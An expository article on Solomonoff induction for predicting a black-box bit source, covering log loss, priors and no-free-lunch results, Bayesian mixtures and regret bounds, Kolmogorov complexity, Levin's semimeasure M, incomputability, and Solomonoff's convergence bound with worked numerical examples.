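# Predicting a black box from its outputs alone: Solomonoff induction and its limits

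## What it means to predict a box that cannot be opened

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction for an observer who sees the sequence of symbols a source produces, but nothing of the source itself, and wants probabilities for what comes next. Ray Solomonoff published the theory in 1964, and Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made it rigorous some years later. The method takes every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and combines their predictions according to those weights. No computer can carry this out in full, but people study it because they can prove a good deal about it, and because the proofs bear on the philosophical problem of induction, the question of what, if anything, justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

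Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of formalising induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, works from much the same theorems but concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction. They disagree mainly about the value of the assumptions behind those theorems.

### The game and its score

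We can picture the source as a sealed box that emits a 0 or a 1 on every turn. A predictor is a rule that assigns a probability to the next bit, given any finite record of past bits. It gives this probability before the bit appears, and the record is its only evidence. Restricting the box to two symbols loses little generality, because larger alphabets can be encoded in bits. Many tasks that do not look like sequence prediction can also be restated as sequence prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of classification, where the sequence lists each known item followed by its label, then the new item, and the next entry is the label to be predicted.

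The usual score is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that appeared. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 0.99 gives about 0.014 bits. A probability of zero gives an infinite loss.

Accurate probabilities do best on average under this score. Suppose a box emits 1 with probability 0.7 on every turn. A predictor that gives 1 a probability of 0.7 loses about 0.88 bits a turn on average. One that gives it 0.9 loses about 1.10 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would lose by giving 0.5.

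Log loss also adds up neatly. A predictor's successive probabilities multiply to give the probability that it assigned, in advance, to the whole record. Call that $\mu(x)$ for a record $x$. The empty record has probability 1, and the probabilities of a record's two continuations add up to its own, $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$. An assignment with these properties is a measure. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss on a record of $n$ symbols is

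$$L_\mu(x_1\dots x_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log_2\mu(x_t\mid x_1\dots x_{t-1})=-\log_2\mu(x_1\dots x_n).$$

The higher the probability a predictor gave a record beforehand, the better it does on that record. A predictor's regret against another is its total loss minus the other's on the same record.

### A known law and an unknown one

If the observer knows the box's law, prediction is just arithmetic. Suppose the box tosses a fair coin and emits every result twice. The records 001 and 0011 then each have probability 1/4, so after 001 the next bit is a 1 with probability $(1/4)/(1/4)=1$. After 0011, the same calculation gives a 1 with probability 1/2. This is called conditioning, and is written $\mu(1\mid x)=\mu(x1)/\mu(x)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the probability of the record $x$ under the box's law. Hutter (2001) notes in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* that Bayes' rule gives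 the probability of every next symbol whenever the true distribution is known.

Without the law, something has to stand in its place: a measure over records that the observer settles on before any bit arrives. This is the prior. The obvious candidate is the one that seems to take no sides, with all records of the same length equally likely, so that $\lambda(x)=2^{-n}$ for every record of $n$ bits. Now let the box emit a thousand 1s. The probability of another 1 is

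$$\frac{\lambda(1^{1001})}{\lambda(1^{1000})}=\frac{2^{-1001}}{2^{-1000}}=\frac12.$$

The answer would be the same after a million 1s. An observer with this prior learns nothing from any record, because treating all sequences as equally likely amounts to being certain that the box is a fair coin.

One might spread the indifference over something else. Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that the box is a coin of unknown bias and treated all biases as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials this gives the next success a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Rathmanner and Hutter point out a defect. However long the run of 1s, Laplace's prior leaves the hypothesis "only 1s, for ever" at probability zero, since a single exact bias has no share of a continuous spread. They describe a repair that puts half the prior on that hypothesis and half on Laplace's spread. Their formulas give the following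 figures for two possible records of a thousand bits:

| Prior | Chance of another 1 after a thousand 1s | Total loss on a thousand 1s | Total loss on 1010… |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records equally likely | 1/2 | 1000 bits | 1000 bits |
| All biases equally likely | 1001/1002 | about 10 bits | about 1004.7 bits |
| Half on "only 1s", half on all biases | 1 − 1/1,004,004 | about 1 bit | about 1005.7 bits |

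The better one of these priors does on the run of 1s, the worse it does on the alternating record, and none of them takes the alternating pattern into account. Some tradeoff like this is unavoidable because the probabilities of all $2^{1000}$ records add up to one, so a predictor that gives more to some records must give less to others. If every record were equally likely, no predictor could beat a constant 1/2 on average. In machine learning, results of this kind are called "no free lunch" results.

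Some philosophers have still hoped to derive induction from indifference. Roger White argued in 2015 that an indifferent observer should expect a world where induction works. Barnett and Li reply in *Fool Me Once* that, in White's own test cases, assuming indifference makes induction no more accurate than random guessing, as in the table's top row.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs an argument David Hume made in 1739: every inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes that nature will continue as before. Logic alone cannot establish this assumption, because nature could change without contradiction, and experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it. In the game, a 0 can follow a thousand 1s without contradiction, and the behavior of other boxes that carried on as they began is only useful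 evidence if this box resembles them.

Rathmanner and Hutter dismiss the premise behind the no-free-lunch theorems as absurd for any real situation, since nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next one is as likely to be white. They may well be right in that case, but rejecting the premise means assuming instead that structured sequences are more likely than unstructured ones. They acknowledge that Solomonoff's method assumes some structure in the environment. Every prior is an assumption about the box, and *Not Bayes*, a chapter on the limits of probabilistic reasoning, draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that different domains need different logics of induction, because any such logic restricts what can happen and no restriction holds in every domain. Solomonoff's approach assumes that one restriction is weak enough to work in nearly all of them.

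### Three choices that make it mathematics

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, sets out what one must decide before "predict the unknown box" becomes a definite problem: which sources are possible, how to score a predictor against a source, and how much each source counts towards the total. (He is mainly after agents that are part of the world they predict, where all of these decisions become harder.)

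Solomonoff allows the box to contain anything computable. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Soares considers every Turing machine whose output tape only moves forward, so the machine cannot change a bit after writing it.

Soares scores the predictor by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the bits the machine wrote. This is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The sum runs up to the last bit the machine writes, since some machines stop.

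If only one source had any weight, the best predictor would have that source written into it and would learn nothing. Soares instead bases the weights on Occam's razor, the maxim that prefers simple explanations, and gives a machine whose description takes $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. He argues that because there are $2^N$ explanations that are $N$ bits long, any particular long explanation can have only a small share of the total.

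The best predictor starts with all the machines at their weights and, after each bit, strikes out those that wrote a different bit. Let $a$ be the total weight of the surviving machines whose next bit is a 1, and $b$ the weight of those whose next bit is a 0. Predicting a 1 with probability $p$ on this turn adds $a\log p+b\log(1-p)$ to the total score, and calculus shows that this is greatest at $p=a/(a+b)$. Suppose the surviving machines that write a 1 next have descriptions of 5 and 9 bits, and the only one that writes a 0 has a description of 8 bits. Their weights are 1/32, 1/512 and 1/256, so the best prediction is 17/19, or about 0.89. This procedure is Solomonoff induction in its simplest form.

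### Programs, K, and two kinds of computability

The length of a machine's description is defined only relative to a language, which a universal Turing machine can provide. As Sterkenburg describes it, a universal machine takes the index of any other machine and an input, reconstructs that machine, and computes what that machine would compute on the input. The universal machine used to measure lengths is called the reference machine, and its inputs are called programs.

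Programs here are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where each one ends. If the reference machine reads random bits, they begin with a particular program of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. They can't begin with two different programs, so the weights $2^{-\ell}$ of all programs add up to at most one and can serve as a prior.

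The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program for it on the reference machine. A string of a million 1s has a small $K$, since a short loop prints it. Most strings can't be compressed much. Fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs are shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one $n$-bit string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. Sterkenburg warns that, for a given sequence, someone who picks the two machines afterwards can make the difference as large as they like.

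Both sequences and measures can be computable. A sequence is computable if some program prints every bit of it in order, as programs can for 010101… and the binary digits of π. A measure is computable if some program can take any record and any desired accuracy, calculate the record's probability to that accuracy, and stop. A fair coin has a computable measure, which gives each record of $n$ bits probability $2^{-n}$. With probability one, however, no program prints the coin's output, because there are only countably many programs and the coin has probability zero of producing any sequence from a countable list. A box can therefore follow a computable law and emit an incomputable sequence. Every computable sequence also has a corresponding computable measure that puts all its probability on that sequence. Computable measures are therefore the wider class, and a theory that handles them also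 handles deterministic boxes with computable output.

### Mixtures and the regret bound

Once components can involve chance, striking out is too blunt, because a fair coin never flatly contradicts a record. The general tool is the Bayesian mixture. Take a list of measures $\nu_1,\nu_2,\dots$ and positive weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$ that add up to one, and define

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

The list of measures may be infinite, but it must be countable, because positive weights on uncountably many measures cannot have a finite sum. The computable measures are countable because each has its own program, and there are only countably many programs.

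We predict with the mixture by conditioning as before, $\xi(1\mid x)=\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. This is the same as averaging the components' predictions with weights that we update after every bit. We multiply each weight by the probability its component had assigned to that bit, then rescale the weights to sum to one.

For example, a mixture could give weight 1/4 to "only 1s", 1/4 to "1010…" and 1/2 to the fair coin. It first predicts a 1 with probability 3/4. After a 1 comes, all three components have weight 1/3, and the next prediction for a 1 is 1/2. A second 1 eliminates the alternating component, leaves weight 2/3 on "only 1s" and 1/3 on the coin, and raises the prediction to 5/6. A third 1 raises it to 9/10. The mixture gave the record 111 a probability of $3/4\times1/2\times5/6=5/16$, so its total loss is about 1.68 bits, compared with zero for "only 1s". If the 1s continue forever, the loss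 approaches 2 bits but never exceeds it.

That ceiling is no accident of the example. Every term in the sum that defines $\xi$ is zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ w_i\,\nu_i(x)\quad\text{for every component } i \text{ and every record } x.$$

This property is dominance. The bound on regret takes two lines from there, as in Sterkenburg's proof:

$$L_\xi(x)-L_{\nu_i}(x)=-\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\nu_i(x)}$$

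$$\le\ -\log_2\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(x)}{\nu_i(x)}=-\log_2 w_i .$$

Neither line depends on where $x$ came from. The mixture loses at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits more than component $i$, whether the record comes from one of the components, from a source that no component resembles, or from an opponent who picks each bit to increase the mixture's loss. In the example, the mixture loses at most 2 bits more than "only 1s" and at most 1 bit more than the coin, on any record of any length.

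If the list contains every computable measure, each with weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the measure's complexity, then the regret against any computable predictor is at most its $K$. (The weights add up to less than one, and scaling them up only tightens the bound.) *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses weights of this form for Solomonoff's prior, taking $K$ to be the complexity of each component's position in a fixed list, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the corresponding result. On the all-zeros sequence, the universal predictor does worse than a machine that prints only zeros, but its extra loss cannot exceed that machine's complexity. Because the bound does not grow with the record, the expected extra loss per symbol tends to zero, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes for a comparison with the true law. A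 predictor of complexity 500 may be ahead by half a bit per symbol after a thousand symbols, but by at most 0.0005 bits per symbol after a million.

However, the guarantee only limits how much worse the mixture does than its components, so if every component does badly on a record, the mixture may too. Sterkenburg finds that bounded regret also doesn't ensure the stronger result that the mixture's predictions converge to a good component's predictions on every sequence. And the mixture over all computable measures is not computable, nor is any other universal predictor.

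### What "the source is computable" assumes

Doing about as well as rival predictors requires no assumption about the box, but for the predictions to approach the box's own probabilities, the box's law has to be among the components. Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable for a law if its predictions converge, with probability one, to that law's probabilities, and optimal if its loss stays close to that of any computable predictor. Anyone who treats reliability for computable laws as reliability in general must hold that only computable sources occur. One version of that view is the physical Church–Turing thesis that nature is computable, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate.

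The assumption allows randomness, since the fair coin's law is computable. It also sets no limit on the program's length or running time, so a law that takes a billion years to calculate each probability still counts. *The New AI*, an overview of optimal learning methods, calls the assumption "apparently harmless", and Rathmanner and Hutter observe that people seldom consider incomputable hypotheses outside mathematics. According to *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, the method finds whatever effective structure the environment has. "Effective" means computable here, so this claim relies on the same assumption.

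Physics gives some support to the assumption that the box is computable. Geroch and Hartle (2018), in *Computability and Physical Theories*, observe that the familiar theories all yield their predictions by an algorithm, though they find signs that one approach to quantum gravity may not. Soares grants that the Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but he argues that a theory of learning should not presuppose that present-day physics is correct, since the world once looked Newtonian. Observing the box cannot settle the matter either. Every finite record is the output of some program, even if that program only lists the record's bits, so no finite record can contradict the assumption.

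The statistician M. J. Schervish put the objection most memorably in 1985, the year in which he published a commentary on Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, a theory of when forecasts count as objectively correct. Nature, he wrote in words that Sterkenburg quotes, is not to his knowledge "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Statisticians have to calculate their forecasts, which is a good reason to restrict predictors to computable ones and no reason at all to restrict boxes. Schervish also had a theorem to go with the quip. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) credits him with a proof that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many of the sequences that it might meet. (A calibrated forecaster is one for whom, among the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 per cent.)

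Sterkenburg compares the natural reply to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. Nobody can show that the method succeeds everywhere, but perhaps one can show that it succeeds wherever any method does. The regret bound gives roughly this guarantee, if "any method" means any computable predictor and "succeeds" means low log loss. The mixture can therefore still be useful when the box follows an incomputable law, because its loss stays within $K$ bits of every computable predictor's. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff's predictor may even converge on some incomputable measures. But on some boxes every computable predictor does badly, and there the bound alone guarantees very little.

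## A box that runs one fixed program

A box that runs a single program, with no input and no randomness, prints an endless sequence such as 010101… or the binary digits of π. It is the opposite extreme from the boxes that defeat every computable predictor, because a computable predictor with the same program written into it has no loss. The only difficulty is that the observer doesn't know which program the box runs. By the regret bound, a mixture that includes this predictor loses at most a fixed number of bits, however long the record grows. Solomonoff's predictor M is such a mixture, although its usual definition doesn't look like one.

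### Coin tosses on the input tape

The definition needs a monotone machine, which is a Turing machine that reads its input and writes its output in one direction, without erasing, so reading more input can only lengthen what it has printed. Let the reference machine be a universal monotone machine whose input bits are fair coin tosses, and let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with the record $x$. This definition goes back to Solomonoff, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still uses it.

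We can also write $M(x)$ as a sum. Call an input string $p$ a minimal program for $x$ if reading $p$ makes the machine print something that begins with $x$, and reading any shorter beginning of $p$ does not. No minimal program for $x$ is the beginning of another, so, as with self-delimiting programs, we can add up their weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

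The condition under the sum means that $p$ is a minimal program for $x$ on the reference machine $U$.

The prior that made all records equally likely treated each output bit as a fair coin toss, so it learned nothing. M uses the coin tosses as input to a universal machine instead, and Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that the no-free-lunch results then no longer apply. Suppose a 50-bit program prints 1s for ever. Random input begins with that program with probability $2^{-50}$, so under M a run of a thousand 1s has probability at least $2^{-50}$, compared with $2^{-1000}$ under the earlier prior. The same lower bound holds for a run of a million 1s.

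The mixture appears when we look at how a universal machine uses its input. It first reads a code $c_i$ for some machine $T_i$ and then imitates $T_i$ on the remaining random bits. As Sterkenburg shows, this gives

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(c_i)}\,P_i(x),$$

where $P_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, fed random bits, prints an output beginning with $x$. So M is a weighted sum of the output distributions of all monotone machines, and dominance and the regret bound apply to it. The first formula is a mixture as well. In that one each component is a single program that puts all its probability on its own output, and all the chance lies in which program the coin tosses happen to spell out.

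### Four programs and one record

A real reference machine has infinitely many programs, so to calculate by hand we can replace it with a toy machine that has four. Input beginning with 00 makes the toy print 0000… forever, 010 makes it print 0101…, 011 makes it print 0111…, and 1000 makes it print 01000… with only 0s from then on. These four programs have weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16, respectively. On any other input the toy prints nothing.

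Suppose the box runs the second of these programs. All four output 0 first, so the first bit does not distinguish them, and we can start counting from the second bit.

| Bit of the record | Weight of the programs still in play | Weight of those that print this bit | Probability given to it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second: 1 | 9/16 | 5/16 | 5/9 | 0.85 |
| third: 0 | 5/16 | 3/16 | 3/5 | 0.74 |
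| fourth: 1 | 3/16 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| every later bit | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |

The three probabilities multiply to 2/9, so the total loss is $\log_2 4.5$, about 2.17 bits. It never grows after that because only one program is left.

When the box is about to print its second bit, the program for 0000… is the shortest one left and has 4/9 of the remaining weight, more than any other. The other three programs share the remaining 5/9 and all print a 1. A predictor that followed only the shortest surviving program would therefore guess wrong, while the mixture favors the correct bit. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) studies a predictor that keeps only the largest term of the sum that defines M. On computable sequences, this predictor converges to the right answers, but he proves fast convergence only for the value it gives to the bit that occurs. The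 value it gives to the other bit can take a long time to approach zero.

We could also have counted the predictor's loss on the first bit. The toy prints nothing on 7/16 of its random inputs, so $M(0)$ is 9/16 and the first 0 adds another 0.83 bits. This brings the total to exactly 3 bits, which is the length of the input 010.

### A limit on the total loss

On a universal machine the total can come out lower than the length of the box's program, because other programs that print the same sequence add to $M$, but it can't come out higher. Let $p$ be any program that prints the endless sequence $\omega$. Whenever the random input begins with $p$, the output agrees with $\omega$ for ever. Hence $M(\omega_1\dots\omega_n)\ge 2^{-\ell(p)}$ for every $n$, and taking logarithms gives

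$$-\log_2 M(\omega_1\dots\omega_n)\ \le\ \ell(p).$$

The left side is the total log loss on the first $n$ bits. We get the best bound from the shortest such $p$, so the total is at most $K(\omega)$ plus a constant. ($K(\omega)$ is here the length of a program that prints $\omega$ and never stops, as *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* also has it. The constant covers the difference between self-delimiting programs and those of a monotone machine.)

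A bound on total loss also limits the number of bad predictions. Each bit that M gave a probability below one half adds more than one bit of loss, so if the shortest program is 50 bits long, there are fewer than 50 such bits in the endless record. Each bit that M gave a probability below 0.99 adds at least about 0.0145 bits of loss, so there can be at most about 3,450 of those. For any threshold below 1, M's probability for the correct bit eventually stays above it, so that probability tends to 1, whether the record is the digits of π or a run of 1s.

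Hutter states the result in terms of M's doubt at each step, by which we can mean one minus the probability it gave to the right bit. Since $1-q\le-\ln q$ for any probability $q$, adding up over the record gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(\omega_t\mid\omega_1\dots\omega_{t-1})\bigr)\ \le\ \ell(p)\ln 2.$$

All the doubt that M will ever have about a box with a 50-bit program adds up to less than 35.

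Could a better predictor get away with much less than $K$? Not on all boxes at once. Any predictor gives some string of length $k$ a probability of $2^{-k}$ or less, and so loses at least $k$ bits on it. If the box prints that string and then only 0s, its program need not be much longer than $k$ bits. For M itself there is a sharper statement, because its loss on a record and the record's complexity are nearly the same quantity. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the two inequalities, each up to a constant:

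$$-\log_2 M(x)\ \le\ K(x)\ \le\ -\log_2 M(x)+K(n),$$

where $n$ is the length of $x$. So M can't predict a complex record cheaply, even when the box is deterministic. It has to pay for almost every bit of complexity that the record has shown so far.

### Programs that stop printing

The toy machine's silent inputs caused little trouble because they dropped out before the first bit. A program that goes silent later causes more. Suppose the machine has a fifth program, 1001, with weight 1/16, which prints 01 and then runs for ever without printing anything else. After the record 01, the remaining programs have a total weight of 6/16. Those that print 0 next have 3/16, and the one that prints 1 next has 2/16. The predictions are therefore 1/2 for 0 and 1/3 for 1. They add up to only 5/6, because the remaining 1/6 belongs to the program that prints nothing more.

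On a universal machine the same happens after every record. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, notes that for each $x$ there are programs that print $x$ and then stop, or run on without further output, so that

$$M(x0)+M(x1)<M(x).$$

A semimeasure is a function that satisfies this with $\le$ in place of $<$ and gives the empty record at most 1. The shortfall at $x$ is the probability that the output is $x$ and nothing more, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains for semimeasures in general.

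The box never stops printing, so none of the silent programs can be the right one. But we can't discard them all at the start, because no algorithm can find them all. A program might print 01, then try whole numbers one after another in search of a solution to some equation, and print its next bit only when it finds one. To classify it, we would have to know whether the equation has a solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops, and deciding whether a program will ever print again is just as hard. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) conclude in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who wants to approximate Solomonoff's method must include the defective programs along with the sound ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, following Péter Gács, defines a version of M without the defective programs,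 but the definition gives no procedure for removing them.

Keeping them makes $M$ approximable from below. At stage $s$, we run every input of up to $s$ bits for $s$ steps and add up the weights of the minimal programs found so far whose output begins with $x$. The machine never erases output, so a program stays counted once it has been counted, and the totals rise towards $M(x)$ without exceeding it. We never know how far the current total is from $M(x)$, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print $x$.

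M's lost probability is unavoidable. Hutter observed in 2003 that if a proper measure can be approximated from below, it can also be approximated from above. The probability of a record is one minus the total probability of all the other records of its length, so lower bounds on those give an upper bound on this one. If M were a proper measure, we could tighten both bounds until they gave its value to any accuracy we chose, and we would know when to stop. M would then be computable, which no universal predictor can be.

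M's predictions are a little harder to approximate than M itself. The probability of a 1 after $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$, and since our estimates of both numbers keep rising, their ratio can go up and down. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions are not approximable from below. They are only limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value but gives no error bound along the way.

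This part of the theory is mostly Levin's. Sterkenburg writes that Solomonoff's 1964 paper proposed several models of prediction, including the plain mixture over all computable measures, which Solomonoff knew to be incomputable. In work from 1970 and 1971, Levin repaired a flaw in the definition by random input. He widened the class of components to all semimeasures approximable from below. A program can list these semimeasures by listing the monotone machines, whereas no program can list the computable measures. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* credits Levin with proving that M dominates every member of this class, to which M itself belongs.

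Sterkenburg is not sure how much the wider class achieves. If we accept a predictor that can't be run, we could instead use the mixture over computable measures, which also succeeds on every computable sequence and doesn't lose any probability. That seems right about the guarantee. Levin's version is better only if we want to approximate $M$, and even then the predictions have no error bound.

One proposal treats the lost probability as the chance that the sequence ends, which some authors call a chance of death when the predictor belongs to an agent. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and they think it is just as natural to treat the lost probability as ignorance. The usual remedy is normalised M, which rescales the predictions to add up to one. In the example, it turns 1/2 and 1/3 into 3/5 and 2/5, as if the fifth program were absent. The choice matters little for a box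 with a fixed program, because the doubt in M's predictions at each step already includes the lost share, so the bound on total doubt covers it too.

### When the errors come

Hutter remarked in 2005 that bounds like these two limit how often the predictions can be off by a given amount but don't determine at which steps this happens. A bound on the total therefore gives no guarantee for the next bit after the first $n$.

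We cannot calculate, from the length of the box's program, a time by which M has made its last bad prediction. Take a box that simulates another program, prints a 0 for each step that program takes, and switches to printing 1s forever if that program stops. The box's own program is only slightly longer than the one it simulates. After a long enough run of 0s, M assigns the first 1 a probability below one half, since its probability for another 0 tends to 1. We could therefore use a formula for the time of the last bad prediction to calculate how long a program of a given length can run before it stops. With that, we could decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

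*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) bounds future loss by a form of the complexity of the box's law given the record so far, plus a term that depends on the record. Hutter illustrates an earlier bound of the same kind with a box that shows the same picture at every step, where the picture has a complexity of about a million bits. The bound on total errors is nearly a million, which is useless. But once the first picture has appeared, the law "the same again" takes only a few more bits to describe, so the bound on future errors falls to a small constant.

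How sure does M become about a single next bit? For a box that prints only 1s, Hutter finds that the probability of a 0 after $n$ of them is

$$M(0\mid 1^n)\approx 2^{-K(n)},$$

up to a constant factor. To see where this comes from, think of a program that prints $n$ 1s and then a 0. It needs a fixed routine and a description of $n$, and nothing else, so it has a weight of about $2^{-K(n)}$, and the first $n$ bits do nothing to rule it out. For most $n$ the value is below $1/n$. When $n$ is a simple number it is much larger. The number $2^{20}$ has a far shorter description than most seven-digit numbers, so after 1,048,576 ones M gives a 0 a noticeably higher probability than it did shortly before.

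Hutter admits that this looks odd and only partly defends it. Some things do happen at round numbers, such as the software failures people anticipated for 1 January 2000, but nothing happens on most such dates. The bound on total doubt prevents the spikes from being too high too often. They also smooth out if the observer doesn't know when the sequence began and has to average over possible starting points.

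In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike contrasts M's small number of errors with its slow convergence, writing that M's probability for the right next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. This cannot be literally true for every step. The function $1/t$ is computable, and if the doubt at step $t$ stayed above it from some point on, the total doubt would be infinite, which the bound rules out.

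Two related claims do hold. First, for any computable rate that shrinks to zero, however slowly, M's doubt about the next bit will exceed that rate infinitely often, at the simple values of $t$. Second, the probability that the rule will ever break shrinks more slowly than any computable rate. After a million 1s, the programs that print 1s up to position $10^{10^{10}}$ and then a 0 still have all their original weight. Eliminating every late-breaking program of up to $k$ bits would mean waiting until the last of them broke, and that waiting time grows faster than any computable function of $k$. So an observer who uses M may be nearly certain of the next thousand bits and still have almost as much doubt as before that the run will last forever.

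### Predicting without identifying the program

These results don't show that M identifies the program the box runs. In the 1960s, E. Mark Gold studied a task closer to finding the program, called identification in the limit. After every bit, the learner has to name a hypothesis, which here would be a program. It succeeds if, after finitely many changes, it settles on a program that prints the box's sequence, even if it can't tell that it has settled.

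A learner with unlimited powers could do this by always naming the shortest program whose output agrees with the record, using alphabetical order to break ties. Only finitely many programs come before the first correct one in this order. Each of them eventually prints a wrong bit or stops printing before the record ends, and once all of them have been ruled out, the answer never changes. But to find the shortest program, the learner must know which programs will still print something, so it faces the same obstacle as anyone trying to rule out the programs that won't.

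Even this learner may not identify the program inside the box. Suppose a 10-bit program prints 0101… by alternating between two instructions, and a 14-bit program prints the same sequence by counting the positions and testing whether each is even. Their outputs can't be used to distinguish them. In the mixture, their weights start at a ratio of 16 to 1 in favor of the shorter program. Each bit multiplies both weights by one, so the ratio is still 16 to 1 after a billion bits. If the box runs the longer program and no others print this sequence, M's weight for the true program never rises above 1/17. The predictions are no worse for this, because the other 16/17 goes to a program that prints the same bits.

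## A box that mixes a program with chance

The box's program may also toss coins. On every turn it might toss two fair coins and print a 0 only if both land tails, which is equivalent to tossing a single coin that shows 1 with probability 3/4. A more elaborate program could use the record so far to choose which coin to toss. In each case the law is a computable measure, and the right answer is a probability. Even an observer who knows the 3/4 law loses about 0.81 bits a turn on average, so M's total loss grows without end. The earlier limit on total loss doesn't help, because no program prints a typical run of coin tosses. We can still hope that M's probabilities approach the law's.

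Solomonoff proved in 1978 that they do. Let $\mu$ be the box's law and $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that calculates it. Write $x_{<t}$ for the record before turn $t$, and $\mathbf E$ for an average over records, each counted with its probability under $\mu$. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E\Bigl[\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr]\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+c,$$

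where the constant $c$ depends on the reference machine but not on $\mu$. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the bound in this form. The same holds for the probability of a 0, so if we add up the squared errors on both symbols, the bound doubles to $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant.

### Proof of the bound

The proof measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ assign probabilities to the same outcomes, the divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is

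$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

This is the average extra log loss from predicting with $Q$ when the outcomes follow $P$. It is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are the same and positive otherwise. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. On the 3/4 coin, a predictor that always predicts 1/2 has a divergence of 0.131 nats, or 0.189 bits, on every turn.

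Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, sketches the proof in a few lines and points out that dominance is the only fact about M that it needs. It gives $M(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)-c'}\mu(x)$ for every record $x$, with another constant $c'$. So $\mu(x)/M(x)$ is never more than $2^{K(\mu)+c'}$, and the divergence over whole records of $n$ bits satisfies

$$D_n=\sum_{x}\mu(x)\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}\ \le\ (K(\mu)+c')\ln 2 .$$

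Next we split this total into turns. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the logarithm of $\mu(x)/M(x)$ is a sum with one term for each bit. Averaging each term gives the chain rule for divergence,

$$D_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf E[d_t],$$

where $d_t$ is the divergence between the two predictions for bit $t$, given the record before it.

Pinsker's inequality then turns each $d_t$ into a squared error. If the law gives a 1 probability $p$ and the predictor gives it $q$, the inequality says that $d\ge 2(p-q)^2$. To check it, hold $p$ fixed and look at how $d-2(p-q)^2$ changes with $q$. Its derivative is

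$$(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-4\right).$$

Since $q(1-q)$ is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until $q$ reaches $p$, where it is zero, and rises afterwards.

Pinsker's inequality requires probabilities that add up to one, but M's add up to less. Milovanov therefore gives the missing probability at each step to the symbol whose error we are not measuring. This doesn't change the error we are measuring, and it can only raise the probabilities of records, so dominance still holds. The expected squared errors over the first $n$ turns therefore add up to at most $D_n/2$, which is at most $(K(\mu)+c')(\ln 2)/2$. This bound is the same for every $n$, so it also holds for the infinite sum.

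### Numbers for a biased coin

Suppose that the 3/4 coin has $K(\mu)=20$, and ignore the constant. The sum of expected squared errors is then at most $10\ln 2$, about 6.9. Every prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 690, however long the box runs. For errors above 0.01 the limit is about 69,000. Pinsker's inequality makes these bounds slightly loose. An error of 0.1 on this coin adds at least 0.0232 nats to the relative entropy, while the inequality guarantees only 0.02. Using the exact value lowers the 690 to about 600.

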